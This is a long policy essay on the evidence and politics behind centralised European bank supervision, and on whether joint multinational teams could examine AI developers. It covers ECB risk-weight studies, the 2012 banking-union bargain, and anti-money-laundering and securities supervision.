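The models of the locally supervised banks improved, while those of the larger banks that moved to central supervision got slightly worse, with the deterioration among safer borrowers. Haselmann and colleagues also found that these larger banks' estimates of default risk became more alike. The spread of the estimates relative to their average shrank by 6% compared with locally supervised banks, and by 9% among low-risk borrowers. They interpret this as a loss of information. A supervisor who knows a bank's customers well can insist on a low estimate for one firm and a high one for another, while a distant supervisor asks for more caution with every firm.

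This fits the prediction of Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, but a well-informed supervisor could produce the same pattern just by being cautious. If the supervisor requires the bank to assume at least a 0.5% chance of default for every firm, a firm at 0.1% and another at 0.4% get the same estimate. The bank can no longer rank them, and its estimates become more alike, even if the supervisor knows which firm is safer. Adding the same safety margin to every estimate would also shrink the spread relative to the average. The large banks' models were still better than the small banks' after the move, though the small banks were catching up.

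Either way, a bank has less reason to prefer the safer of two firms if it must hold the same capital against loans to both.

Separate evidence suggests that supervisors lose information when they are farther from the banks they oversee. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026) cites a study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who found that when American supervisors closed field offices, the affected banks became more likely to fail. European joint teams keep local examiners, so they should lose less information than the American supervisors did.

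The ECB limits how far a team can depart from the common method. In the annual review, a computer calculates a score from the bank's data, and the team may then adjust it within a set range. A separate department compares the result with those of similar banks at home and abroad to find outliers. Buch (2025), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, defended this approach in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*. The paper she discussed, on American bank ratings from 1998 to 2020, found that examiners' judgment improves forecasts but also adds "noise", because two examiners may rate the same bank differently.

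Comparing teams across countries can help catch a German team that is too lenient with a German bank, but it may also discourage a German examiner from giving an unusual score for a good local reason. Buch reports that the ECB's teams often adjust the automatic score and tend to respond in similar ways to the same signals, such as a rise in bad loans. This suggests that the teams are consistent, but it doesn't show how often a team knew something about a particular bank that the formula missed.

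### Where the risky loans went

A bank that needs more capital for a loan can raise the capital or lend less. The banks that moved to central supervision mostly lent less. After the change, their lending to a given firm fell by about 10% relative to lending to the same firm by locally supervised banks. Lending to the riskiest quarter of firms fell by a further 10% to 15%. For new loans to risky firms, the gap was over a third.

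Total lending in Germany did not fall. Loans from banks under ECB supervision stayed roughly constant, while locally supervised banks expanded quickly and took on many of the riskier customers. Banks changed their bond holdings faster than their loans, because they can sell a bond in a day but usually have to wait for a loan to mature. The banks that moved to ECB supervision cut their holdings of bonds rated below investment grade by about two-thirds compared with those that did not.

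Some firms could not easily switch banks. A firm that had borrowed only from banks that moved to central supervision had about 10% less debt, 5% lower sales and 2.5% fewer employees than a similar firm that had borrowed only from locally supervised banks. Because these figures compare the two groups, some of the difference may come from locally supervised banks lending more than before. The differences are still large for a reform that left the rules unchanged.

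Haselmann and colleagues are undecided about whether the shift in lending from large banks to small ones made the banking system safer. A small bank does less damage when it fails and is easier for authorities to wind up. But the small banks had less sophisticated risk management and a more lenient supervisor, and one recession could hit many of them together. The shift is also partly a correction, because large banks had been using unrealistically low risk weights to win customers, and some of the loans they gave up had been too cheap for their risk.

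How much risk can move depends on how much of the banking market remains outside central supervision. In Germany, the ECB supervised 67% of banking assets after the change, so banks holding the other third could take over risky customers. In France, it supervised 92%, which left banks holding 8% of assets to do the same.

### Evidence from other countries

The German authorities might have been unusually lenient with large banks, so it matters whether the same thing happened elsewhere. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) combines credit registers from 15 European countries for 2012 to 2017, with more than 280 million observations. It measures a firm's riskiness by the share of its loans that were more than 90 days overdue, and tests whether banks that moved to ECB supervision lent less to firms with a poor repayment record.

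Banks that moved to ECB supervision lent less to firms with worse payment records. In Italy, Portugal and Spain, where governments had been under financial stress, a firm with a payment record one standard deviation worse received about 8% less credit from these banks. In less stressed countries such as Germany and Austria, it received about 5% less. Firms with no overdue loans received 11% to 15% more. That increase is hard to reconcile with the general cut in lending that Haselmann and colleagues found in Germany. If it is right, the ECB mainly made banks stop propping up customers who were never going to repay and lend to better ones instead.

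The effect was strongest in countries with weak public institutions and at banks with assets of several hundred billion euros. It was no stronger at each country's biggest bank than at others, though in a small country the biggest bank may not be large by European standards. If dominant banks had captured their national supervisors, those banks should have changed the most. Altavilla and colleagues therefore doubt that capture was the main problem, whereas the German study points towards it. Both studies found that national supervisors had been more lenient with very large banks.

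A newer version of the paper, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), also examines how well equipped national supervisors had been, measured by their qualifications, hours of training and number per bank. It lists supervisors' ability, their resources and their concern about employment at the borrowing firms among the reasons central supervision made a difference. A country with too few trained examiners could have fixed part of the problem by hiring more.

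Three of the four economists who wrote the 2019 version worked at the ECB, and few outsiders can repeat the work because the data are confidential. There is no sign that this affected the results, but studies by people with no connection to the ECB would still be useful.

Baum and colleagues, at a research institute and two universities in Germany, used the published accounts of 3,804 euro area banks from 2010 to 2021, which cover a longer period than the other studies but in much less detail. Banks under the ECB had more capital and were further from insolvency than one would otherwise expect. Their loans grew about 2.7 percentage points a year more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly faster growth to growth six points slower. The longer record therefore neither confirms nor refutes that central supervision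 reduces lending overall.

Baum and colleagues did find that lending became steadier. A bank's annual loan growth strayed about 17% less from what was normal for that bank and year, so a bank that used to be 6 points above or below normal would now be about 5 points off. Sudden stops in lending hurt firms, so steadier lending may be worth some lost growth. The effect was larger in countries whose supervisors had fewer postgraduate degrees and less training, which is consistent with the newer findings of Altavilla and colleagues.

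They also found that locally supervised banks lent more in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the other banks' assets. This looks like the counterpart of the German shift. But the link was weaker where a few large banks dominated the market and stronger where banks as a whole had got rid of more bad loans, so healthier banking systems may be part of the explanation. Baum and colleagues fairly describe their whole analysis as "descriptive rather than causal".

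### Other changes at the same time

The effects of central supervision are hard to isolate because other things changed around the time it began in November 2014. New EU capital rules had applied since January, and extra requirements for the largest banks followed. The ECB had just finished reviewing the banks' balance sheets. The economy was recovering, and the ECB was making borrowing cheaper, which encourages banks to take risks.

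Comparing loans to the same firm controls well for the economic recovery, since a firm whose orders pick up becomes a safer borrower for all its banks. It doesn't control for anything that affected large banks as a group, so Haselmann and colleagues repeated their main comparison with different sets of banks and over different periods.

| Comparison | Extra rise in risk weights (percentage points) |
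|---|---|
| All banks that moved, against all that stayed | 7.1 |
| Without the period from December 2012 to November 2014 | 7.8 |
| Without the three largest banks | 6.4 |
| Without the seven largest banks | 6.0 |
| Only banks with assets below €50 billion | 4.1 |
| Only banks that stayed, with an imaginary threshold at €15 billion | 0.2 (not significant) |

The last two rows are the most useful because they help test whether large banks simply became more cautious after the crisis. If they had, the larger of the small banks should have done so to some degree, but they did not. Among banks of fairly similar size, those that moved to central supervision still raised their weights. The 4.1 points is a rough figure because the data include few loans from these banks.

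Altavilla and colleagues made comparable checks for lending. They found similar results when they looked only at the three banks just above the threshold for ECB supervision and the three just below it in each country. They found no such change in the Czech Republic and Romania, which are in the EU but outside the euro area. Since EU capital rules apply there too, the rules alone are unlikely to explain the change. In the stressed countries, banks changed their lending when the ECB took over, not when they learned a year earlier that it would.

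The evidence for the lending cut in Germany is weaker. The largest banks faced extra capital requirements because of their importance to the financial system, which would have made them lend less under any supervisor. When Haselmann and colleagues left those banks out, the remaining banks still cut lending to risky firms, but the estimated cut in lending to safer firms shrank from 8% to about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra requirements may therefore explain much of the overall decline. Another possibility is that the remaining banks had mostly German examiners and so had not yet experienced much central supervision. The cut in lending to risky firms is better established than the 10% overall cut, and it is consistent with credit register data from elsewhere.

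The effects of the balance-sheet review are the hardest to separate from those of the new supervisor. Excluding the months of the review does not remove its lasting effects, since a bank that had to reclassify a customer in 2014 would still report a higher risk in 2016. *Stressed Banks*, by Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues, studies the review itself. After the ECB announced it, the banks under review sold riskier securities and lent less. Investors outside the banking sector, especially those with close ties to the reviewed banks, bought the securities. After the review, the banks bought riskier securities again. Some of the apparent effect of the new supervisor could therefore be the effect of an inspection whose date the banks knew in advance.

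This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to centralise, because the review was part of the reform, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to set up permanent joint teams, since a thorough one-off inspection would be far cheaper. Risk weights were still higher in 2015 to 2017, which suggests that continuing supervision had some effect of its own. The comparison of differently staffed teams also suggests this, because all those banks had been through the same review.

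There is strong evidence that the reform as a whole made large banks report their risks more realistically, and good evidence that they lent less to firms in trouble. The evidence that mixed nationality caused these changes is suggestive and rests mainly on one test in one country.

### What depends on bank capital rules

The 7 percentage point figure is specific to banking, where required capital depends on the bank's own estimate of risk. The cut in lending and the effects on firms' sales and jobs also work through capital, since a higher risk weight makes a loan more expensive for the bank to keep. An AI developer has no equivalent requirement, so a stricter reading of its safety tests would not automatically raise its costs.

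The favouritism towards large banks is less specific to banking. It depended on a number that the firm produced itself, a supervisor with discretion to accept it, and firms important enough to make leniency tempting. Capital rules determined only the form the leniency took. The finding that outsiders treated firms more equally also applies more generally, as does the risk that distant examiners know less or that local ones stop looking.

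Stricter supervision can increase bank lending. After the financial crisis, the US Congress abolished the lenient federal supervisor of savings and loan associations and moved its banks to stricter supervisors. *The death of a regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, uses this change to study lending. Altavilla and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the paper, report that stricter oversight led to more lending. Banks that have to acknowledge their bad loans may also manage the rest of their lending better.

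Risky loans moved to smaller banks partly because of capital rules and partly because one market had two supervisors. Risk weights gave larger banks more reason to sell. But any system that supervises the largest firms closely and leaves the rest to a more lenient supervisor gives customers and risky business somewhere to go. A bad loan does less harm at a bank small enough to fail without wider damage, whereas a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it comes from a small developer.

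## The political conditions for centralising bank supervision

Almost none of this evidence existed in June 2012, when euro area governments agreed to put their largest banks under a central supervisor. They had refused for decades, and several dropped their opposition within a few weeks.

### Decades of refusal

When the European Commission first tried to harmonise Europe's banking laws, in the 1960s, it did not dare to propose a European supervisor. Mourlon-Druol's *Banking Union in Historical Perspective* reconstructs the attempt from archives. The Commission's draft of July 1972 covered licences, capital ratios, deposit insurance and the winding-up of failed banks, all in one directive. Government experts met 21 times between 1969 and late 1973 without agreeing. Britain, which joined the talks in 1972, supervised its banks informally and had little written banking law. A British Treasury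 official warned that the Commission's system "would destroy London's advantages". The Commission gave up on a single law and turned to smaller ones.

National supervisors had meanwhile begun to meet regularly, and some privately hoped their group would grow into a European authority. The Bank of France made clear in 1974 that it opposed giving the group such powers.

The plan for a single currency gave centralised supervision a better chance. In November 1990 the heads of the national central banks proposed that the future ECB might also supervise banks. The French Treasury led the opposition, against the advice of the Bank of France and with British and German support. Véron thinks the large countries' governments wanted to keep using their banks for their own purposes, which is part of what he calls banking nationalism. At a meeting in November 1991, France, Germany, Luxembourg and Britain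 voted to delete the ECB's supervisory role from the draft treaty, while Italy, Spain, Portugal and Denmark voted to keep or strengthen it. The Dutch, who were chairing the talks, saved the clause by making it very hard to use.

That clause is now Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets EU governments give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervising banks and other financial firms, except insurers, but only if every government agrees. Before 2012 they had used it once, for a minor matter.

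### The loop between banks and governments

Having to rescue a weak bank can damage a government's finances, and a government with weak finances damages its banks, because they own its bonds and depend on its promise to rescue them. In the euro crisis each problem made the other worse. Economists call this the bank-sovereign loop, using "sovereign" to mean a government that borrows.

Suppose a country has a GDP of €200 billion and its banks lose €60 billion, which the government borrows to replace. Investors begin to doubt that the government can repay its debts, and its bonds fall by 15%. The banks own €40 billion of those bonds, so they lose another €6 billion, a tenth of the original rescue. If every further rescue causes new losses in the same proportion, the total cost is

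€60 billion × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1² + …) = €60 billion / (1 − 0.1) ≈ €67 billion.

If the banks owned €200 billion of the bonds, the first fall in bond prices would cost them €30 billion, or half of the rescue. The total rescue would then be €60 billion / (1 − 0.5) = €120 billion, which is 60% of GDP. If each euro of rescue caused at least a euro of new losses, no rescue would be large enough. A country with its own currency can usually stop this because its central bank can buy the government's bonds, but euro area countries had given up that option.

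In Ireland, the loop began with the banks. The government guaranteed nearly all their debts in September 2008, wrongly believing the banks were solvent, and the cost forced Ireland to ask for an international loan in 2010. In Greece, the loop began with the public finances. When the government cut what it owed to bondholders in 2012, the losses wiped out much of the Greek banks' capital.

In the late summer of 2011, French banks had trouble borrowing dollars, and investors wondered whether even France could afford to support them. The scare lasted only a few weeks, but Véron believes it led some French Treasury officials to think that protecting the state's own credit might mean keeping more distance from the banks.

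### The bargain of June 2012

By spring 2012, Spain was the most urgent case. Its savings banks had lost heavily on property loans. The euro area was setting up a common rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), to lend to governments in trouble. But a loan to the Spanish government would add to Spain's debt and so feed the loop. The alternative was for the ESM to put capital directly into Spanish banks, so that all euro area countries shared the risk. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EBA had called for this since August 2011, and Germany had always refused.

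On 26 June the finance ministers of Germany, France, Italy and Spain met secretly in a hotel at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. According to Véron, Germany's minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, offered to accept direct aid if there was genuine European supervision. He had good reason to expect the French to refuse, but Emmanuel Macron, then an adviser to President François Hollande, accepted at once on Hollande's behalf and proposed using Article 127(6). The participants deliberately left out deposit insurance, which was sensitive in Germany.

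The euro area leaders met in Brussels on 28 June. Their officials had drafted a promise of "interim solutions", which would have let the ESM help banks while the new supervisor was being set up. The leaders of Germany, Finland and the Netherlands objected, and the promise was removed. Before dawn on 29 June, the euro area leaders published a statement calling for a decision on the new supervisor by the end of 2012. They added that once the supervisor was working, the ESM "could, following a regular decision, have the possibility to recapitalize banks directly".

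Governments centralised supervision but largely abandoned the promise of direct aid to banks. German officials began to back away from it within weeks of the agreement. Spain's banks received about €41 billion, but as a loan that the Spanish state had to repay. The ESM gained the power to put capital directly into banks in 2014 and has never used it.

Spain and Italy may also have got help from the ECB in return. On 26 July its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and the two countries' borrowing costs soon fell. Herman Van Rompuy, who had chaired the summit, said later that the leaders' commitment to common supervision gave Draghi the opening he needed. Other participants deny any link, and Draghi only hinted at one, since a central bank is not supposed to bargain with politicians. Véron's account of these weeks relies partly on interviews with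 unnamed people, some of whom probably exaggerate their role in saving the euro, but the published statement and the later fate of direct aid support its main points.

### Why the crisis of 2008 was not enough

An acute crisis is the most obvious condition for such a change, but not a sufficient one. The autumn of 2008 was just as frightening and led to much less. At Germany's insistence, governments agreed then that each country would look after its own banks. In February 2009 an expert group under Jacques de Larosière, a former governor of the Bank of France, concluded that supervisors' work to prevent crises was "not fit for purpose". It still wanted to leave daily bank supervision to national authorities.

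Governments followed this advice and set up three European agencies: the EBA for banks, one for insurance, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The agencies started work in January 2011 and could settle some disputes between national authorities. But a country could refuse to carry out certain decisions if it thought they would affect its public finances.

This safeguard made sense while each country paid for its own banks, but by 2012 that was no longer the case. Spain needed other countries' money, and the ECB had lent huge sums to banks whose condition it could not check. The governments that might have to pay for Spanish banks now wanted a say in their supervision. A shared financial stake therefore explains much of what people usually attribute to the crisis.

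Countries outside the euro could choose whether to join the banking union, and only Bulgaria and Croatia did, both while preparing to adopt the euro. Denmark and Sweden studied the question in 2019 and stayed out, although Nordic banks do a lot of cross-border business. This also fits the idea that governments give up supervision when they share the losses, and not simply because their banks are international. But countries outside the euro have no seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which is a good reason to stay out whether or not losses are shared.

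The crisis determined the timing. By September 2012 many investors thought the worst was over, which made it easier for Germany to abandon direct aid. Common supervision went ahead anyway, probably because the leaders had already named a legal basis and a deadline for it.

### A creditor that could refuse

On 27 June 2012 Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, told her parliament that countries could share liability only once they had joint control. Germany could insist on this because the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, could not put money into banks without German consent. Germany had been just as rich in 1991 and 2008, when it opposed central supervision, but its position changed when other countries asked it to pay for their banks.

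Germany was not firmly committed to central supervision, however. If Schäuble expected France to refuse, he may have set the condition partly to avoid paying. Germany's large commercial banks had wanted a European supervisor for years, but its savings and cooperative banks opposed one, and most finance ministry officials did not want the ECB to take the role.

Germany also had to accept the new supervisor for its own banks, because a permanent common supervisor requires creditors to submit to it too. Creditors that inspect only their debtors' banks create something like the rescue programmes of Ireland and Spain, which ended when the crisis did.

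### A legal route and a body to do the work

Article 127(6) sped up the change but could not have caused it, since it had been available for two decades. A new treaty would have needed ratification in every EU country, with a referendum in some. Because the article already existed, the Commission could publish a draft law in September 2012, ten weeks after the summit, and the ECB could take over supervision in November 2014.

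Another legal route was Article 114, which covers the single market and does not require unanimity. EU legislators had used it to create the EBA, and as late as June 2012 some observers expected the EBA to get the new powers. But EU court rulings limit how much discretion legislators can give to an agency. The ECB's legal position is stronger because the treaties themselves established it. Using Article 127(6), though, confined the ECB to supervising the soundness of banks, which is one reason money laundering stayed with national authorities.

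The ECB was an obvious candidate to supervise banks. No single government controlled it, it had money and a reputation for competence, and it seems to have studied taking on supervision even before the summit. The EBA looked weaker because the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia had passed the EBA's stress test in July 2011, and governments had to rescue the bank three months later.

Not everyone fully trusted the ECB, though. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had long worried that supervising banks would distort decisions on interest rates. Germany agreed anyway, and the law kept supervisory and monetary work apart inside the ECB. So governments can accept a central body they do not fully trust, as long as they trust it more than they trust one another's supervisors.

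### The price of agreement

Because Article 127(6) requires unanimity, even countries that did not intend to join could block the new system. Britain used its position to obtain new voting rules in the EBA, so that euro area countries voting as a bloc could not always outvote it. Changing those rules required the European Parliament's consent, which gave the Parliament a veto too. It used this veto to obtain, among other things, access to confidential records of the ECB's Supervisory Board.

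The Commission had proposed putting every bank, however small, under ECB supervision. France then suggested leaving out banks with assets below €5 billion, and Germany wanted the limit at €100 billion. Germany came down to €50 billion, on condition that its savings banks and the regional Landesbanken stayed out. The two sides settled on €30 billion without any special exemption, and twelve institutions from Germany's savings and cooperative networks came under direct ECB supervision.

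The concession to Britain was unavoidable because Britain could have stopped the law, but the one for small banks may not have been. German negotiators passed on their banks' demand for a full exemption but, as Véron recounts, never made it a condition of agreement. The concession also did little harm, since the exempt banks held a small share of the system's assets and the ECB was glad to have less work in its first years. An exemption like this is reasonable when the exempt firms are unlikely to cause the kind of loss that justified central supervision. It still carries some risk, as the movement of risky borrowers to small German banks shows.

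### Rival explanations

Scholars disagree about which of these conditions mattered most. Some think governments were bound to centralise eventually because the old arrangement could not work. The Dutch economist Dirk Schoenmaker calls the problem the financial trilemma: countries cannot have stable banks, an integrated market and national supervision all at once. Officials had made similar arguments since the 1970s, and in 1998 the IMF warned that the ECB might soon have to take a leading role in supervision. The crisis proved them right about the problem, but the trilemma had existed since the euro began, so it cannot explain why governments waited until 2012 or why they stopped short of common deposit insurance.

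A second group of scholars explains the outcome by national interests. Germany wanted to limit what it might have to pay, France and the southern countries wanted help for banks, and Britain wanted protection from the euro bloc. The record of the negotiations supports this well, down to the haggling over small banks. It explains France's agreement less well. The French government had defended national supervision for decades, and its officials reportedly considered Schäuble's condition one they would never accept, so an explanation based on fixed interests would have predicted a refusal.

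Other researchers emphasise the role of EU officials. Van Rompuy had published a plan recommending Article 127(6) on the day of the airport meeting. Nielsen and Smeets, two political scientists whom Véron cites, describe the Commission and the ECB as "jointly drafting" the law that followed. The officials' role helps explain why governments acted so fast and chose the ECB, but not why they agreed at all, because EU officials had been making such plans since the 1970s and governments had ignored them.

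David Schäfer, another political scientist, stresses the role of ideas. IMF staff described the loop in early 2009, and in November 2011 the German government's own economic advisers called for action to break it. By 2012 hardly anyone in the negotiations disputed the diagnosis, so it was difficult to argue that each country should rescue its own banks. But the diagnosis supported common deposit insurance equally well, and governments left that out.

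Chance also played a part. Hollande had taken office only in May, and his advisers had not spent the previous five years defending French policy on banks. Véron gives individual leaders considerable credit and quotes Nielsen and Smeets's view that "there was nothing inevitable about the banking union". This is hard to test, because we cannot know how the airport meeting would have gone with a different French president.

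The national-interest explanation is the most convincing account of why governments struck a bargain, provided it allows for France's alarm in 2011. It explains both the half of the bargain they kept and the half they dropped. EU officials and the existing treaty article mainly determined the new supervisor's form.

### Money laundering

The EU has since centralised part of its anti-money-laundering supervision without a debt crisis to prompt it. The Danske Bank affair and scandals in Latvia and Malta embarrassed governments in 2018. The EBA's vote not to act on the Danske case showed that governments could expect little from supervisors judging one another. In November 2019 Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Latvia jointly called for a European supervisor. The Commission proposed one in 2021, and legislators adopted the law in 2024.

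The Anti-Money Laundering Authority, based in Frankfurt, began work in 2025. From 2028 it is due to directly supervise about 40 financial firms, chosen from high-risk firms that operate in at least six EU countries. A board of six full-time members makes the decisions about these firms, though national supervisors can comment on them.

Governments were exposed to one another's mistakes, because dirty money that enters through a weakly supervised bank in one country can move freely to all the others. But no country was asking another for money, so no creditor could demand control in return. Governments also had to create a new body because there was no existing one they trusted to do the job. Article 114 provided the legal basis, so no single government had a veto.

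Centralisation therefore doesn't strictly require an acute crisis and a demanding creditor, but it was slower and smaller without them. The ECB took over supervision of about 120 large banks 28 months after the summit. Direct supervision against money laundering will start more than nine years after the Danske scandal broke, and national authorities will keep supervising nearly all the other firms.

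### Securities markets

The EU is also arguing over who should supervise stock exchanges and the firms that complete trades. This area has had no crisis or major scandal, and the case for a central supervisor is mainly efficiency. In June 2025 the commissioner for financial services, Maria Luís Albuquerque, argued that differences between national supervisors often stop firms from using their right to operate throughout the EU, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission examines centralised financial supervision models*. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving ESMA, the securities agency in Paris, much wider powers.

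Finance ministers agreed their position on the package on 9 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) calls the package the "centrepiece" of its plan for Europe's capital markets. ESMA would supervise the most significant cross-border trading venues, as well as major central counterparties and securities depositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). A central counterparty stands between buyer and seller in case one fails to pay, and a depository holds and transfers securities.

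The exceptions are large. Germany pushed to keep Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, under its national supervisor. *Council plans take Aquis, BME out of Esma oversight* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the resulting exemption also covers three other operators, including BME, which runs Spain's exchanges. *EU Friday* (Mulder, 2026), a Brussels public affairs firm's newsletter that is scathing about the deal, reports that national authorities would also be able to pause most of the decisions that move to ESMA's executive board.

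Euronews' *EU countries agree to shift major financial market oversight to ESMA* (2026) presented the agreement as a gain for the agency. Luxembourg, which had voted against a supervisory role for the ECB in 1991, found the agreement acceptable, according to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026). But El Español's *El Ecofin descafeína la supervisión centralizada de los mercados de capitales* (2026) reported Albuquerque's warning that it would not reduce fragmentation.

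Firms are divided much as German banks were in 2012. Euronext runs exchanges in several countries and would like a single supervisor. It leads an industry group that criticised the ministers' compromise. *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the group wants the move to ESMA to take no more than a year.

In December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for a stronger version. ESMA would supervise all central counterparties and depositories, as well as significant trading venues and crypto firms (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes*, 2026). The Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate the final law. ESMA will probably gain some powers, but perhaps not over the exchanges that matter most to their home countries.

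This package needs only a qualified majority of governments, while a single government could have blocked ECB supervision. Ministers still offered less than they had in 2012, so the voting rule was evidently not the main obstacle. Governments had little to fear from keeping the existing arrangements, since few taxpayers expect to pay for a badly supervised stock exchange abroad.

The four cases make it possible to state the conditions more strictly.

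| Condition | Agencies of 2011 | ECB supervision | Anti-Money Laundering Authority | Securities markets, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one government faces a failure it cannot contain with its own means | Not yet clear in 2009 | Yes, Spain | No | No |
| Other members expect to bear part of the damage | Little; each country paid for its own banks | Yes, through the ESM and the ECB | Yes, though mostly not in money | Little, except from central counterparties |
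| A member whose help is needed can refuse it until it gets oversight, and accepts the same oversight at home | No | Yes, Germany | No | No |
| Existing law allows binding decisions on individual firms without a new treaty | Yes, within limits | Yes, Article 127(6) | Yes, Article 114 | Yes, Article 114 |
| Members trust an existing body more than one another's authorities | No | Yes, the ECB | No, they created a new one | Partly, ESMA |
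| Reluctant members or firms can stay out without defeating the purpose | Hardly arose | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because large exchanges would stay out |
| Result | Common standards; banks stay with national supervisors | About 120 large banks within 28 months | About 40 firms from 2028 | No final law |

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially as several of the conditions were present together only in 2012. A legal route existed in all four cases, so they provide no evidence of what happens without one. The second condition has the best support, because members centralised at least some supervision where they expected to suffer from one another's failures and kept it themselves where they did not.

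### Why common deposit insurance stalled

Common deposit insurance would weaken the loop more directly than common supervision does. Suppose a bank fails and its country's insurance fund is €7 billion short of what it owes depositors. Today the government would probably have to borrow the money. With a common fund, banks across the euro area would cover the shortfall.

Whether that is fair depends on how often each country needs help. Take two countries of equal size. In any year, the chance of a €7 billion shortfall is 3% in the first and 1% in the second, so on average the first pays €210 million a year and the second €70 million. If they split all costs equally, each pays

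½ × (€210 million + €70 million) = €140 million.

The safer country pays twice as much as before. Banks in the riskier country could pay higher premiums to offset this, but the two governments would then have to agree on how risky each country's banks are.

Member states disagree most about government bonds. Germany has wanted banks to hold capital against their own government's debt before it would consider common deposit insurance. Italy and other countries with high debts fear that this requirement would make their borrowing more expensive. Germany's savings and cooperative banks also have their own schemes for rescuing one another and do not want to pay for foreign banks.

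Banks have largely got rid of their old bad loans, which defenders of the delay used to argue had to happen before countries could share deposit insurance. Beau reports that such loans fell from 6.5% of European banks' lending in 2014 to about 1.8% in 2025, while the average capital ratio rose from 12.5% to 16.3%. Governments are still deadlocked, so the old loans cannot have been the main obstacle. Cahen and Truchet (2024), in *Banking Union*, blame a lack of trust and argue that the largest economies must first become more alike, with sound public finances everywhere. That could take decades. Nobody set so strict a condition for common supervision, which began when the differences between those economies were most alarming.

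Sharing supervision is politically easier than sharing losses. A finance minister who gives up supervision loses some influence over banks, but few voters notice the loss, and the minister gains some protection against other countries' mistakes. Under common deposit insurance, the same minister might have to explain why domestic banks and their customers were paying for depositors abroad. Italy, like Germany, has been reluctant to share losses. In December 2023 its parliament rejected a treaty change that would have let the ESM lend to the common fund for failing banks. That fund, which holds close to €80 billion, exists largely because banks rather than taxpayers paid for it.

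Agreement on shared funding was harder still because supervision came first. In 2012 France and the southern countries accepted common supervision in return for a promise of shared funding later. Once the ECB was supervising their banks, they had nothing comparable left to offer Germany. Countries that want both supervision and funding to be shared would do better to introduce them together, or at least to agree on the date and amount of the payment before they give up control.

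## Whether joint teams could supervise AI developers

Governments that could not agree on sharing losses did agree to put their bank examiners in joint teams. AI institutes might copy that part of banking union without solving the rest. A joint team for an AI developer would give American, British and European examiners, for example, the same files and one report to write. The argument for it by analogy with banking has five premises:

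1. Harm from an AI model can cross borders.
2. A national body gives too little weight to harm abroad.
3. Teams with members from several countries correct this.
4. The members have access and powers that they can pool.
5. The countries whose participation matters would agree.

Hardly anyone disputes that harm crosses borders. The analogy is weakest on powers and on the consent of the United States and China.

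### Harm abroad and who counts it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that national regulation may fail to control the risks of AI even at home, because people can use and misuse AI products from abroad. But much of the harm people complain about is local. If a chatbot gives a Danish teenager dangerous medical advice, Danish and EU law can deal with it. A joint team should leave such cases alone, as the ECB leaves consumer protection to national authorities. It should examine only dangers that no country can keep out, such as large-scale hacking, help with biological weapons, and models that escape their developers' control.

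Home-country bias is harder to carry over from banking, because a government has selfish reasons to prevent the worst AI disasters. Suppose delaying a model for a month costs the United States $1 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A quarter of the damage would fall on the United States. If the disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, the delay saves Americans an average of

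1% × 25% × $1,000 billion = $2.5 billion,

so Washington should delay the model even if it ignores everyone else. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the delay saves Americans only $0.5 billion, although it saves the world $2 billion. With these numbers, a government that counts only domestic harm makes the wrong decision when the disaster would cost between $100 billion and $400 billion. The bias should therefore matter more for a wave of attacks on hospitals than for a pandemic.

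This assumes the government judges the danger correctly. Ho and colleagues warn that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it. A government racing a rival can easily persuade itself that a risk is small, and then expose its own citizens to it as well as foreigners. Foreign examiners who are less invested in the race could help the home country as well as their own.

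The evidence that mixed teams make supervision stricter comes mainly from one comparison of German banks. Those teams also worked for the ECB, so a French examiner who objected to a lenient draft could appeal to someone with power over the bank. A British examiner at an American AI developer would have no such authority to appeal to. Foreign members would still make it harder to hide a bad result, because they would have read the transcripts themselves. A mixed AI team would probably write more honest reports, but it might not lead to stricter decisions.

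### Members with few powers

When the ECB took over bank supervision, national supervisors could already enter banks and restrict their business. Most AI institutes have no such powers over AI developers, and combining institutes that lack these powers would not create them. In a joint team, the British institute could contribute skilled staff, and the AI Office could contribute its legal powers in the EU market. The US government can control exports, but the American center does not hold that power.

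A contract with the developer could substitute for some of the missing law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that American banks were once supervised by agreement among themselves. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house investigated any member bank that people had begun to doubt, published its findings, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. Supervision under statute later replaced this arrangement.

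Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. AI developers don't depend on any comparable club. But governments buy a lot of AI, and they could refuse to buy from a developer that keeps examiners out. This would work best if several large governments did it together.

### The two home countries

Reciprocity helped the euro area's joint teams. Italian examiners help supervise French banks that have Italian subsidiaries, and French examiners do the same for Italian banks with business in France. Most AI institutes have little to offer in return for access to the leading developers, because those developers are American or Chinese.

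European governments could begin by accepting a joint team at Mistral, the French developer, much as Germany accepted ECB supervision of its banks. This would show good faith, though US officials would learn less from examining Mistral than EU officials would from examining OpenAI.

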